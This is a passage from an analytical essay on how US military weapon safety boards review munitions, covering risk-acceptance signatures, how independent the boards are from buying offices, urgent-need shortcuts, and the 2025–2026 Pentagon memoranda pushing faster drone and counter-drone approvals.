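When a weapon is about to enter service, the users' representative is the command designated to speak for the people who will use it. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the signing official's, so a program executive officer cannot satisfy the rule by getting a junior officer to agree.

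A program can lawfully proceed with a risk that the board objects to because the Pentagon's rules let acquisition officials make the decision. Suppose a new Navy rocket has a one-in-50,000 chance, over its life, of igniting when a sailor drops it, which could kill someone. The rules classify the probability as remote and the result as catastrophic, which makes the risk "serious." The board does not concur and wants a new igniter, which would take two years. The fleet is losing sailors to attacks by small boats and wants the rocket now. If the fleet's representative concurs and the program executive officer signs, the rocket can go to sea with the board's objection on file.

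There is a good argument for this arrangement. Kratovil wrote that the board's members must concentrate on safety and rely on the program office for the weapon's performance. They are therefore poorly placed to judge whether sailors are in more danger with the rocket or without it. The users' representative is better placed to judge this, and the concurrence rule gives the people who will handle the rocket a say. The arrangement's weakness is that the main job of the person who signs is to deliver weapons.

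### What a signature achieves

Even if officials can overrule a board, it has some influence when one of them must sign to accept the risk. The program manager has to take the problem to a superior, describe it in writing and explain why the program has not fixed it. Many managers would probably rather pay for a new igniter than explain to an assistant secretary why a rocket might ignite while a sailor is handling it. If someone is hurt later, investigators can find out who knew about the danger and what they decided.

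The Forrestal had no such process for its two worst risks. Its captain never saw the memorandum on connecting the rockets early, and he learned about the old bombs too late to refuse them without cancelling a combat mission. When a senior official must sign before a weapon is fielded, that official makes the decision while there is still time to choose another design.

Officials may also sign out of habit, and there appears to be no public count of how many risks they accept or turn down. The nearest evidence is the Navy's count of waivers and exemptions from its rules on storing and handling explosives. Commands that cannot meet these rules need a waiver, which lasts two years, or an exemption, which lasts five. A senior commander must certify that the operation is necessary, and a board of senior officials reviews each renewal. According to Kratovil, the Navy had 180 waivers and exemptions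 in 1995 and wanted no more than 125 by 2000. By July 1998 it had 114.

If the Department of Defense's explosives safety board rejected the plans for a building the Navy had to have, only the Secretary of the Navy could authorise construction. These authorisations required the most senior approval and were the rarest kind, with six in place in 1998.

These figures suggest that keeping a list of signed exceptions can lead to fixing them. But the Navy also had an investment plan to correct them, and its base closures in the 1990s probably removed some exceptions without any fixes. The waivers also expired, so commands had to keep justifying them. The joint review manual, by contrast, sets no date for renewing the acceptance of a weapon's residual risk.

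### Who decides how likely an accident is

Which official signs to accept a munition's risk depends partly on the estimated probability of an accident, and the 2023 instruction already gave the Air Force's board considerable control over that estimate. The official accepts the risk as the board has assessed it. Program offices must coordinate their assessments with the board and the Eglin engineers before submitting them, and the board's chair signs the package for the board.

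The November 2025 memorandum, which may since have expired, went further and gave the board "exclusive authority" over the probability of each hazard in the item itself.

The invented glide bomb shows how the rule works. Suppose the board estimates that one bomb in 200,000 will explode too soon after release, while the aircraft is still close enough for fragments to destroy it. The fighter's program office then adds a precaution: pilots turn away sharply as soon as they release the bomb. With the turn, the fighter would be out of reach in nine out of ten early explosions. The chance of losing the fighter is now:

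1/200,000 × 1/10 = 1/2,000,000

| | Without the turn | With the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bomb explodes too soon | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Chance that it destroys the fighter | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

The turn makes the fighter ten times safer but doesn't change the bomb. If officials grade the danger to the fighter separately for each bomb, the probability of harm falls from remote to improbable and the risk from serious to medium. This reduction is legitimate because the pilot is safer. Under the Navy's list of signatories, a program manager could then accept the risk without going to the program executive officer.

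Suppose the bomb's program office had used the turn to justify recording a risk of one in 2,000,000 in the bomb's own file. The fighter's engineers might apply the tenfold reduction again and get one in 20,000,000, a tenth of the actual risk. If the Air Force later put the bomb on a slow aircraft that cannot turn away in time, that aircraft's engineers would find one in 2,000,000 in the file, but its crew would face a risk of one in 200,000.

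The rule therefore settles a dispute over where a precaution counts. Under the memorandum's procedure for urgent needs, authorities outside the board's chain of command, such as the aircraft's program office, must contribute to and endorse the analysis of the danger to the aircraft. Only the board's chair can agree to lower the munition's figures, and must do so in writing.

People can still disagree about whether the turn works nine times out of ten, which is mainly for the aircraft's side to judge. They can also dispute the board's estimate of one in 200,000, which may rest on few tests and a good deal of judgment. The memorandum contained no procedure for appealing such an estimate, so a program office that found it too pessimistic would have had to persuade the chair.

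## How independent are the boards of the offices that buy weapons?

The safety boards are outside the program offices whose weapons they review, but they belong to the services that want those weapons. When officials call a board independent, they usually mean only that the program manager does not control it. *Safety in Systems Engineering Technical Review (SETR) Tutorial* (McKinlay, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) uses the word this way for a separate series of Navy engineering reviews. The "independent" leader of such a review comes from outside the program office, but usually from the same systems command, one of the large organisations that buy the Navy's ships, aircraft and other equipment. The leader and the program manager may share a superior a few levels up.

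Six questions give a more exact picture:

| Question | Air Force | Navy | Army (fuzes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the chair? | The Chief of Safety | Naval Sea Systems Command, which gave the post to its safety director in 2022 | The Army Fuze Management Office provides the chairman |
| Who employs the members? | Mostly commands that use weapons | Commands that buy weapons, the fleet, and safety and health bodies | Several Army commands, including in 2011 the centre that designs fuzes |
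| Who pays? | The program, for hazard tests and travel to extra meetings | The program, for its own safety work | Commanders fund their own safety staff |
| Who does the analysis? | Usually the safety engineers at Eglin | The program | The program |
| Who controls the information? | The program supplies the data, and the executive secretary keeps the records | The program supplies the data, and some technical meetings leave no minutes | The program supplies the data, and the board keeps minutes |
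| Does the board record dissent? | Yes, in minority reports | No published rule, except for joint reviews | No published rule |

### Who appoints the chair

The chair of the Air Force's board comes from the Safety Center's weapons safety division and so reports to safety officials. If the buying office at headquarters objects to a certificate, it has to argue its case through the chair's colleagues.

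The Navy's board belongs to Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which also buys ships and combat systems. In 2005 the board's chair came from NAVSEA's ordnance safety activity. In November 2022, NAVSEA (2022) announced that it was moving that activity and the board's staff into a new Safety and Regulatory Compliance Directorate, whose executive director would also chair the board.

The first person in the job, Dale Sisson, was also technical director of the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, a laboratory that develops naval weapons. He led the weapon safety board as a "collateral duty" alongside his main post until the command could fill the job permanently. The board's charter had barred members from reviewing systems they were responsible for. If that rule was still in force and applied to the chair, Sisson would have had to step aside when the board reviewed some of Dahlgren's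 projects.

The reorganisation may also have strengthened the board, because the permanent director was to be a member of the Senior Executive Service, the civilian counterpart of generals and admirals. A program manager would find someone of that rank hard to ignore, but the director still works for the head of NAVSEA.

The Army's chairman is the closest to the designers. His office is part of the Armaments Center, whose engineers design fuzes, so when he reviews one of the centre's designs, he is judging the work of people with the same employer. The board's 1995 charter offers some protection because it came from the commanding general of Army Materiel Command, well above the centre.

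### Who employs the members

Only two of the Air Force board's 14 votes belong to commands whose main business includes buying weapons: Air Force Materiel Command and the Space Force's Space Systems Command. Most of the others belong to commands whose crews will load, carry or fire the munition. These commands have good reason to worry about accidents, but they also want new weapons, sometimes more urgently than the program office does.

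Air Force members can't vote purely on their own judgment either, because they speak for their commands. The Department of the Air Force describes a minority report as the remedy for a member whose command disagrees with the majority. That remedy may not help an engineer who privately doubts a fuze when the engineer's own command wants the bomb.

The Navy's board includes both the commands that buy weapons and members from outside them, such as the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center. The center sends its recommendations to the head of the relevant systems command or to the program executive, so its industrial hygienists can bypass a program manager. They also do not depend on the buying command for their jobs.

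The Navy's fuze panel is much less mixed. On Soto's 2011 roster, 12 of the 14 members worked at three centres that develop weapons or explosives: six at China Lake, three at Dahlgren and three at Indian Head. One came from the bomb disposal technical division and only one from the ordnance safety activity. Nobody from other organisations has a say in the findings except the members of the full board.

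In Janow's chart from the same year, the Army board included people from the armaments centre and its safety office, a missile research centre, the Army Research Laboratory, the command that manages ammunition, the public health command and the command that trains soldiers.

Board members from a safety office are not necessarily independent of the designers. Under *AR 385–10* (2023), the U.S. Army's general safety regulation, commanders choose their own safety directors, who report directly to them, and make sure the safety staff has funding. This helps warnings reach the commander quickly, but a safety official at the armaments centre probably depends on the same commander as the fuze designers. The regulation forbids reprisals against employees who report unsafe working conditions, but a vote against a fuze design may not count as such a report.

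### Who pays

A program pays the travel costs for an extra Air Force board meeting, but this threatens the board's independence less than it might seem. If each trip cost $2,000, bringing in the chair and all 14 members would cost $30,000, which is very little for a missile program. The money covers flights and hotels, not salaries. The members owe the program nothing in return, and the program pays whether they approve or reject the weapon.

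The cost of safety evidence is a bigger concern. Air Force programs must budget for hazard classification and for tests of how the munition reacts to fire, bullets and similar threats. According to McKinlay and colleagues, the Navy's engineering reviews had a check on whether the program's costs included safety work by both the government and the contractor. Safety testing competes for money with everything else in the program's budget. A manager who is short of money can propose fewer tests, and the reviewers must then decide whether the remaining evidence is enough. The Air Force board can respond by withholding approval for a flight test, but the Navy's board can only decline to concur.

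### Who does the analysis

The Air Force has the most independent analysis of the three services, but its analysts work unusually closely with the programs. Duval called his office at Eglin the "engineering arm" of the board. In the same briefing, he told programs that his staff were part of their engineering team and would work with them from the start through every milestone. His staff also helped define the safety requirements in the contract.

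The Eglin engineers help to set the requirements, advise on the design, write the study and recommend whether the board should certify the munition. The executive secretary, who checks the study's quality, also comes from their office. The voting members and their commands' staffs are usually the first people to examine the work who did not take part in it. Eglin usually writes the study, but the board may accept one from another organisation if it considers the writers expert enough.

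At the time of Duval's briefing, the office belonged to the Air Armament Center, which developed and bought weapons and whose slides carried the motto "War-Winning Capabilities…On Time, On Cost". The office is now part of the 96th Test Wing. Testers have less of a stake than buyers in a weapon's schedule, but the wing still comes under Air Force Materiel Command.

In the Navy and the Army, reviewers start from the program's own analysis. The Navy's fuze panel has a useful safeguard, because Soto listed an independent assessment of the fault tree among the items a program should submit. He did not specify how independent of the program the assessor had to be, so a contractor might satisfy the requirement with an engineer from another department.

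### Who controls the information

Under Redington's rule against "secret sauce," a government engineer with the right clearance can look at a contractor's circuit diagrams and question the designer. This gives fuze reviewers in all three services better access than most outside inspectors could expect.

The program still decides which tests to run first and when to reveal a problem. It can also influence what goes into the record. The Air Force board normally puts its safety guidance to programs in its minutes. If a program office believes that including the guidance there might affect its acquisition strategy, the board may have the executive secretary deliver it separately. The executive secretary must keep the correspondence permanently, but someone who reads only the minutes will miss it. The Navy does not record its technical assistance meetings.

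There are sensible reasons for this. A program's managers might not want rival bidders to learn about a design weakness, and an engineer may raise a half-formed worry more readily when nobody is writing it down. But if the weapon later fails, investigators may struggle to find out whether a reviewer had warned about the fault years earlier.

The Air Force has the clearest system for recording dissent, which includes minority reports and written objections from headquarters offices. Joint reviews also record the position of a single service that disagrees with the others. No comparable procedure appears to be public for reviews that the Navy or Army board conducts alone, though the court reporter's transcripts of the Navy board's reviews may contain objections that the findings omit.

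### The case for working closely with programs

The practical argument for boards working closely with the buying offices is that design changes are cheap early on. A 2005 chart from the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, adapted from a NASA document, shows the cost of a change rising as a weapon moves from concept through production into service. The Air Force also wants early contact so that the review has less effect on schedule and cost. A board that waited until the design was finished would be more detached, but it would often have to choose between an expensive redesign and a risk that it could have prevented earlier for almost nothing.

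The need for expertise is an even stronger argument. Fuze design is a small field, and most people who understand it work for the laboratories and companies that make fuzes. Soto wanted panel members with experience in subjects such as initiators, logic devices and weapon design. A rule against anyone from a weapons laboratory would have removed 12 of his 14 members. Their replacements might have been less likely to favour a colleague, but they would probably also have been less likely to notice that a circuit could fail dangerously.

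Practitioners do not seem to see a contradiction between overseeing programs and helping them. The Navy's 2005 briefing describes the board as providing "independent oversight" and also as working "in partnership with Program Managers". In 2011 the organisers of an industry conference asked Janow to explain how to get a program through the Army's fuze board. His emphatic answer was to design and test the fuze properly, and he then spent much of the briefing on what the board would and would not accept. This was friendly advice from a regulator to the people it regulates, and it is hard to see how it made any fuze less safe.

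### The case against

The same closeness gives reviewers reasons to be lenient about a design. Someone who has advised a program for three years may have approved a feature that turns out to be dangerous, and reporting the fault then means admitting a mistake. Even an honest engineer is less likely to question a choice if they remember why it seemed sensible at the time.

People also move between buying weapons and reviewing them. Duval said he had worked in acquisition at Eglin for more than 20 years, serving as a chief engineer several times, and in the safety office for about six. According to Barth, Homesh Lalbahadur, the Army board's chairman, had started at Picatinny more than 40 years earlier. Both men knew their subject firsthand, but they had also spent decades among the people whose work they judged. A younger engineer on a board may expect to need a job from those people one day.

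The Army's fuze office also chairs the group that writes the fuze standards. Ostar-Exel and Picinic report that the group can invite manufacturers to its meetings, and they list the fuze board's mailbox as the group's contact address. It makes sense to consult manufacturers because they know which requirements are impractical. But a company that persuades the group to relax a requirement gains more than one that wins an exception for a single fuze.

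Repeated dealings between boards and programs can weaken or strengthen reviews. If a reviewer is harsh this year, programs may come later and reveal less next year, but a program manager who hides a fault can expect much closer scrutiny of the next weapon. The boards' formal powers limit how long programs can stay away. A program that needs flight test approval must soon go to the Air Force board, while informal early visits depend largely on goodwill.

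There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. No public audit or inquiry appears to have examined whether any of the three boards softened a finding to help a program. The nearest official evidence comes from the U.S. Navy's *Major Fires Review*, which concerns ship fires. The service's second-highest officer asked its investigators, among other questions, why independent oversight organisations, such as the Naval Safety Center, had not been effective in identifying problems for the fleet to act on. The Naval Safety Center also had a seat on the weapon board in 2005, but the question was about fire safety aboard ships, not weapon design. It does suggest that an inspector who is entirely independent of a ship can still miss what is wrong with it or fail to get anyone to act.

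Reviewers' close ties to a program seem most useful while the design can still change and most dangerous when reviewers give the final verdict. The Air Force partly separates advice from the verdict, because the engineers who advise the program do not vote. The Army has the weakest separation, at least when its armaments centre designed the fuze under review.

### Independent of the program, but not of the service

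Each of these boards sits under a military department whose secretary is responsible for both buying weapons and preventing accidents. Air Force board members have instructions to resolve conflicts in "the best interest of the USAF/USSF", which is a broader goal than safety. The department also wants safety standards to get the same consideration as logistics and operational requirements. A member can follow these instructions and still accept some danger to get a badly needed weapon.

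The Secretary of Defense can also tell the boards how to work, as he did in July 2025 when he set a deadline for their answers on arming small drones. The boards have no separate legal foundation. The services created them through their own instructions and charters, which the services can rewrite. The Department of Defense's explosives safety board, which oversees matters such as the storage and transport of explosives, has a firmer position because its duties are in the U.S. Code and only Congress can remove them. But even that board makes its recommendations to the under secretary in charge of acquisition.

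Outsiders can rarely tell whether any of this affects the boards' decisions, because most findings are not public. Air Force safety studies may contain trade secrets and privileged information. Its test reviews have the same disclosure limits as other documents written only to prevent mishaps. Anyone who wants material from an approved study must ask the executive secretary, whose office probably wrote it. The executive secretary also keeps a database of certifications and sends the board's members an annual catalogue of its actions, so the figures needed for an outside audit probably exist.

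Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how a fuze can fail could help an enemy disable it, and engineers may be less frank if their doubts could become public. Counts of refusals, dissents and overruled recommendations would reveal much less, and they would allow Congress or an auditor to check whether a board treats its own service's designs more leniently than a contractor's. At present, the public can read the Air Force board's voting rules but not its votes on particular bombs.

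## What happens when weapons are wanted faster than the boards work?

The services have several lawful ways to get a weapon into use early, most of which limit what the approval covers. A munition might get clearance for one test on a closed range, a trial with troops, or temporary use by the command that needs it. The program still has to produce the missing evidence later. Until then, crews rely more on restrictions and precautions than on proof that the design is safe.

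An "urgent need" is formally a request for a capability that a command makes and higher headquarters validates. A joint urgent need comes from a commander in a current operation, and a joint emergent need comes from one who expects an operation soon. Each service also has its own version of the urgent need for its own forces.

| Shortcut | What it allows | What the program still needs |
|---|---|---|
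| Interim flight clearance (Navy and Marine Corps) | A drone carries and drops a particular munition under agreed precautions | The WSESRB's full review before the service adopts the munition |
| Limited approval (Army fuze board) | An operational assessment | The board's certificates for production and fielding |
| Interim certification (Air Force) | Operational use while headquarters considers the board's minutes | The Chief of Safety's approval |
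| Urgent-need memorandum (Air Force, from November 2025) | A test or temporary fielding, with the known hazards in writing | Full certification |

Sometimes a service waives a rule. During the war in Afghanistan, the Navy did this for Army munitions without thermal protection aboard USS Kitty Hawk. The munitions were no safer in a fire, but the Navy considered the mission worth the danger.

### The Air Force's urgent-need memorandum

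On 13 November 2025, the Department of the Air Force gave its board a separate procedure for urgent needs that cannot wait for normal certification. The board's chair signs a memorandum on the munition's hazards, and the officials who approve tests or temporary fielding take it into account. The Safety Center's weapons safety division can also allow the procedure for needs that nobody has formally validated.

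A hazard memorandum is much weaker than a certificate because it only describes what could go wrong, how often, and what precautions already exist. It may list a hazard because the design breaks a safety standard or because the program has not finished the tests that would normally resolve the question. If a hazard threatens an aircraft or another larger system, an operational official then decides whether to accept the risk.

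The chair also chooses which board members and advisers take part, so a munition could reach crews before most of the 14 commands have examined it. The chair may delegate the signature, but only as far down as the board's executive secretary. Some of the usual requirements still apply. Each hazard needs a rate of occurrence, such as a chance per use, and the memorandum must identify every aircraft or other system the hazard endangers and assess the danger to people on the ground.

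Suppose commanders want the invented glide bomb a year early. Its fuze has been through few cold-weather tests, and the chair estimates a one-in-50,000 chance, each time an aircraft carries the bomb, that it will explode before release. If aircraft carry the bomb 200 times, the chance of at least one such accident is:

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^200 = about 0.4%

A commander who is short of weapons might well accept that risk. But over 5,000 uses, the chance rises to about 9.5%. The estimated risk per use is the same in both cases, so the total risk depends heavily on how long the temporary arrangement lasts.

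The memorandum sets a loose deadline for full certification. Within 180 days of the chair's approval, the program manager "will pursue" full certification for permanent use, which could mean starting the normal process by then rather than finishing it. A manager who cannot meet the deadline has to discuss it with the chair, but the temporary approval does not automatically end.

If the chair signed for the glide bomb on 15 January, the 180 days would end on 14 July. A manager who delivered the final design data that day would miss the July meeting in the invented calendar, so the board would not consider the bomb until 15 November. By then, squadrons could have used it for ten months on the basis of the hazard memorandum.

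The procedure may have lapsed with the rest of the guidance on 13 November 2026. It survives only if the Air Force has written it into a revised instruction or reissued the guidance. If it lapsed, an urgent program would have to use the older options, such as an extra board meeting or a waiver. It is also unclear what would happen to a munition whose hazard memorandum the chair signed in October 2026, because the 180-day duty would have lost its legal basis a few weeks later.

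### What the July 2025 drone order says

Small armed drones are poorly suited to boards that certify one configuration of a munition in one application. They are cheap, there are many designs, and soldiers modify them in the field. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 10 July 2025, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, set a goal of low-cost drones in every squad by the end of 2026. It also called for a buying strategy that would let frontline troops modify their drones within 24 hours.

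Only one sentence in the six-page memorandum concerns the safety boards: "Weapons Boards shall respond to small UAS arming requests within 30 days." (UAS stands for unmanned aerial systems, or drones.) This requires only a response, so a board could approve the request, reject it, or limit the approval to a test. Arguably, a board could also comply by asking for the fault tree on day 29. The memorandum does not say which boards it means, how complete a request must be before the 30 days begin, or what happens if a board is late. Unlike silence from the headquarters offices that review Air Force certificates, a board's silence does not count as approval.

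Even so, 30 days is a tight deadline. The Army's fuze board holds reviews quarterly and the Air Force's board meets even less often, so they would have to give many of their answers between meetings. Boards from several services normally have 45 days to review a simple weapon by correspondence. Under the memorandum, the agency that will run the Pentagon's list of approved drones is to get proper resources, but the weapons boards get no extra staff or money.

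In the rest of the text, Hegseth pushed for speed. He wrote that drone technology was advancing so fast that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", and told senior officers to overcome the bureaucracy's instinctive aversion to risk on matters including weaponizing drones. He also wanted the department to rate program executives by their speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness. In the Navy, program executive officers decide whether to accept "serious" safety risks, so one who took the time to fix a drone's dangerous warhead could get a worse rating for it.

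The memorandum also exempts drones of up to 55 pounds, with few exceptions, from airworthiness requirements and from materiel release, for which the Army normally needs the fuze board's final certificate. This exemption may matter more than the deadline. It mentions drones but not their munitions, so a small bomb dropped by a drone presumably still needs the normal approvals. How the exemption applies to a one-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes, is less clear because the drone and the munition are practically the same object.

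The memorandum left some limits in place. It calls for "safe weaponization" of drones, and colonels may approve tests of autonomous small drones only if these are non-lethal. But it also calls for software updates within hours and nightly retraining of AI models, so the version a board reviewed would be out of date by the next day. The boards could accept this if the explosive stayed safe whatever the software did, so drone makers have a good reason to keep the arming hardware separate from the software and AI models.

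### A test before full review

A week before Hegseth signed his memorandum, the Marines had found a quick way to drop a live munition from a drone. *Marines Conduct Live-Fire Test of Lethal Drone Munitions at Camp Lejeune* (Nygaard, 2025) describes a test on 2 and 3 July 2025 of the Mjölnir, a small finned munition that contains 500 grams of explosive and sprays ball bearings. It can explode on impact or use a laser sensor to explode above the ground. A general had given the training battalion two months to arrange a live drop.

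The Mjölnir had not been through a full WSESRB review. Major Jessica Del Castillo, who planned the drop, said such a review is required to establish that a munition is safe. Instead, Naval Air Systems Command examined the drone's configuration, the range control plan and the safety precautions, and issued an interim flight clearance. Del Castillo compared the exercise to test-driving a car that the Marines were not yet buying.

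The first drop landed 15 metres from its target. On the second day the munition exploded too early, while still falling. Nygaard reports no injuries and does not give the height of the explosion. An early explosion close to the ground might only make the weapon less effective, but one just below the drone could be a serious safety failure, particularly if troops later used the weapon over their own heads.

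The precautions for the test had to allow for a munition that might not work properly, and on the second day, 3 July, it didn't. This was a fair use of a test-only clearance, because the clearance applied to an exercise on a controlled range and the fault gave the developers something to investigate before any fielding decision. The successful drop on 2 July is no substitute for the full review, since one drop is very unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand. The fault on 3 July was presumably much more common than that, though a rare fault could also have appeared by chance.

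### One arming device for many drones

Drones also make the fuze designer's job harder. A quadcopter takes off gently and hovers, without the violent acceleration and spin that a shell's fuze can sense. Designers have to find other reliable signs that the drone is far enough from its operator, and they are tempted to let software judge this.

The Army's fuze board approved a high-voltage safety and arming system from the drone company XTEND for a limited operational assessment, according to BriefGlance's *XTEND Secures U.S. Army Safety Board Approval for FPV Drone Systems*, a business news summary. The system is for first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through goggles. An operational assessment lets the Army learn how the device performs in realistic use. The approval is narrower than the headline suggests, because production and fielding would normally require further certificates.

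BriefGlance presents the decision as validation of XTEND's "software-driven" approach to safety. That seems too strong for a limited approval, especially from a board that assumes in its guidance that software will fail. The device may have enough hardware protection to satisfy the board even assuming the software fails, or the board may have relied on restrictions during the assessment. The summary does not give the conditions.

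The Army is also trying to avoid needing a new arming device for every drone. Its engineers at Picatinny Arsenal have developed a common design standard that lets different warheads plug into small drones. The U.S. Army's *Drone Dominance 'R' Us* describes an arming device in this family that detects which warhead a soldier has attached and adjusts its safety and firing settings to match. The device arms in steps, with messages in the user's goggles to guide them through each one.

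A common arming device could save the boards a lot of work. Suppose the services want to use five warheads on 20 kinds of drone. If each of the 100 combinations had its own arming device, reviewers would have 100 sets of circuits and fault trees to study. With one common device, they could study its locks and electronics closely once, then check each combination for mounting, wiring, radio interference and the way the drone flies. Those checks are still necessary because a device that is safe on one drone might sit next to a powerful transmitter on another. The feature that recognises warheads also creates a hazard, because if the device misidentified a large warhead as a small one, it might arm too close to the operator.

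DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* reports that the National Armaments Consortium, a group of more than 1,200 companies, universities and other organisations, wants standard drone fuzes. Its director, Ben Harris, expected the government to guard safety and industry to object when a requirement would slow production. He expected the two sides to then settle on a few concepts that were both safe and easy to make. Harris thought that modified versions of systems already known to be safe could be ready in about 12 months, but that a new type of fuze would be harder. The 30-day deadline covers only the board's answer, and much of the rest of the wait is engineering.

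The Pentagon has also picked five "preferred munitions" from 17 vendors for its $1.1 billion program to buy cheap attack drones. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) reports that evaluators looked at how each one worked with several electronic arming devices and whether it suited the drones in the competition. One winner, Bravo Ordnance, started in 2025 and advertises custom warheads in two weeks or less. "Preferred" is a purchasing term and does not mean that a munition has been certified as safe. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Five companies win the Pentagon's drone munition lethality prize challenge* reported that the program would help drone makers meet the safety qualifications. The program also planned explosive tests of the winning munitions between June and August 2026, after choosing them.

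### The accident that injured a soldier

An Army explosives safety specialist thought the rush was already causing harm. In a March 2026 memorandum, the specialist, a civilian employee with more than 20 years in Army safety, in and out of uniform, wrote that the department was in such a hurry over drones that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". The specialist described how a munition on a small drone had exploded and injured a Special Forces soldier. CBS News reported on the memorandum on 15 May in *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards* (2026).

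The Daily Beast's *Secret memo calls out Pentagon Pete for drone mishaps* reports that soldiers were troubleshooting the drone when the charge exploded as someone disconnected it. The soldier had a concussion and minor cuts to the arm and face. The specialist suspected static electricity or a stray current from a poorly secured relay switch inside the drone. The Pentagon did not immediately reply to The Daily Beast's request for comment.

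The boards know both suspected causes from the Forrestal's rocket and their standard tests for static. A competent review of this drone would probably have covered the relay and the steps for disconnecting the charge.

The Daily Beast does not report whether any board had reviewed the munition, and the lesson of the accident depends on that. If a board had approved it, reviewers missed a familiar hazard or soldiers used the munition outside the conditions of its approval. If no board had seen it, the accident is an example of what can happen without review. The specialist's memorandum praised the ability of Special Forces to improvise, which is weak evidence that soldiers had put the device together themselves. One accident also cannot show that drone munitions are becoming more dangerous. That would require counts of accidents and of munitions handled, before and after the push for speed.

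### When a refusal needs an explanation

The Pentagon put further pressure on slow reviews in autumn 2026, this time for weapons that defend against drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary credited to the department, officials must document any refusal to let a unit use a counter-drone system and send their reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defenses against drones. If an authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy dated 5 November tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

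Under the normal rules, an official who wants to go ahead despite a serious hazard must describe the hazard and sign for it. Now an official who wants to hold back must also write a justification, which goes to an organisation whose job is to get the weapons into use. This requirement has some merit, because a base that cannot shoot down an attacking drone is also in danger, and reviewers rarely have to answer for delays. But having to justify a refusal also gives a doubtful reviewer another reason to approve the weapon.

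The same memorandum bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This may be the most sensible of the time-saving measures. The task force will keep shared technical data, hazard assessments and approved precautions for these reviews, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Engineers in one service could then start from another's test results.

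How far this overrides the Air Force's refusal to accept other services' certificates depends on what counts as the same use. If an Army interceptor guards an Army base and then an Air Force base next door, a second full review would probably add little. On a ship, however, the same interceptor would sit in a magazine near fuel and powerful radars, and the Navy could reasonably call that a different use. According to the summary, approvals may also be interim, conditional or time-limited when testing supports a low or "manageable" risk, and the memorandum does not authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or the troops.

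Officials who buy weapons have also gained a say in safety standards. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth's memorandum of 29 June, created an office to direct the purchase and fielding of most unmanned systems, including aerial drones of up to 1,319 pounds, and to oversee the counter-drone task force. The office must "review, revise, and establish" safety certification standards for the programs in its portfolio. It is also the milestone decision authority for the programs the department assigns to it, and in the Army that authority can let a program proceed without the fuze board's certificate.

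The June memorandum does not mention the weapon safety boards. It gives the new office the power, within the law, to halt the fielding of any system, a power none of the boards has. But the official with that power also has to deliver drones in large numbers, under a memorandum that calls speed of execution "paramount". The fuze standards have so far come from a working group of engineers who have no production target. If the new office sets less strict rules for drones, a board could apply them correctly and still pass a more dangerous munition.

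### Better review or less of it?

Some of the speed could come from better review that removes duplicated work. If the boards examine a common arming device thoroughly and share the results, a new drone can be ready sooner with no loss of evidence. The ban on repeat reviews could have the same effect wherever the conditions of use really are the same.

In the examples where a munition actually moved faster, part of the review was postponed. The Marines dropped the Mjölnir before its full review. XTEND's device got a limited approval. The Air Force's urgent-need route lets commanders use a munition whose safety tests are incomplete, as long as someone has written down the hazards. Such a postponement can be reasonable for a range test with nobody nearby, but it is harder to defend when a temporary approval has no firm end date or when thousands of soldiers handle the munition.

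Exempting small drones from materiel release reduces review more clearly than the 30-day deadline does, at least for the drone itself. The deadline's effect on safety depends on why reviews used to take longer. If requests were waiting to be read, a deadline might not reduce safety. If the boards needed the time to study fuze circuits, they must now find more engineers, ask fewer questions, or refuse more often. The July memorandum did not provide more engineers, and later pressure on counter-drone reviews has made it harder to refuse.

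Other checks may not catch what the boards miss. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported a watchdog's finding that staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The finding concerned operational testing, which is separate from the boards' work, but testers who use a weapon in realistic conditions sometimes find hazards that reviewers missed on paper. With fewer testers, those hazards are less likely to be found.

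So far, postponing or reducing review has put munitions on ranges and perhaps in units, while the gains from better review are still mostly planned. That could change as standard arming devices spread. A proper comparison would require the number of arming requests since July 2025, how long each board took, how many it refused, and how many accidents followed. The counter-drone memorandum will produce a record of delays and refusals, but that record cannot show which of the rejected weapons would have hurt somebody.

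## Have the boards made weapons safer?

The boards have probably made American weapons safer, but the public figures are too limited to show by how much. Munitions accidents as large as the 1960s disasters have become much rarer. However, the services changed many other things in the same years, and no board appears to publish a count of the dangerous designs it has caught.

Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

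| Evidence | Why it would help | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rates before and after the boards began | A fall that other reforms cannot explain would count in the boards' favour | Lists of major Navy accidents, and a few years of Navy and Air Force counts |
| Designs that changed because a board insisted | Each case would connect a board's work to a particular hazard | Design guidance and a few examples, but no totals |
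| Certified munitions that later failed | They would reveal what reviewers miss | Scattered accidents, usually without the munition's review history |
| Weapons fielded without review | They would provide a comparison group | Isolated cases, including some recent drones, but no accident rates |

### The Enterprise fire

The WSESRB first met officially on 22 May 1968, to review the exploder of the Mark 48 torpedo. On 14 January 1969, the carrier USS Enterprise caught fire off Hawaii on the last day of an inspection before it sailed for Vietnam.

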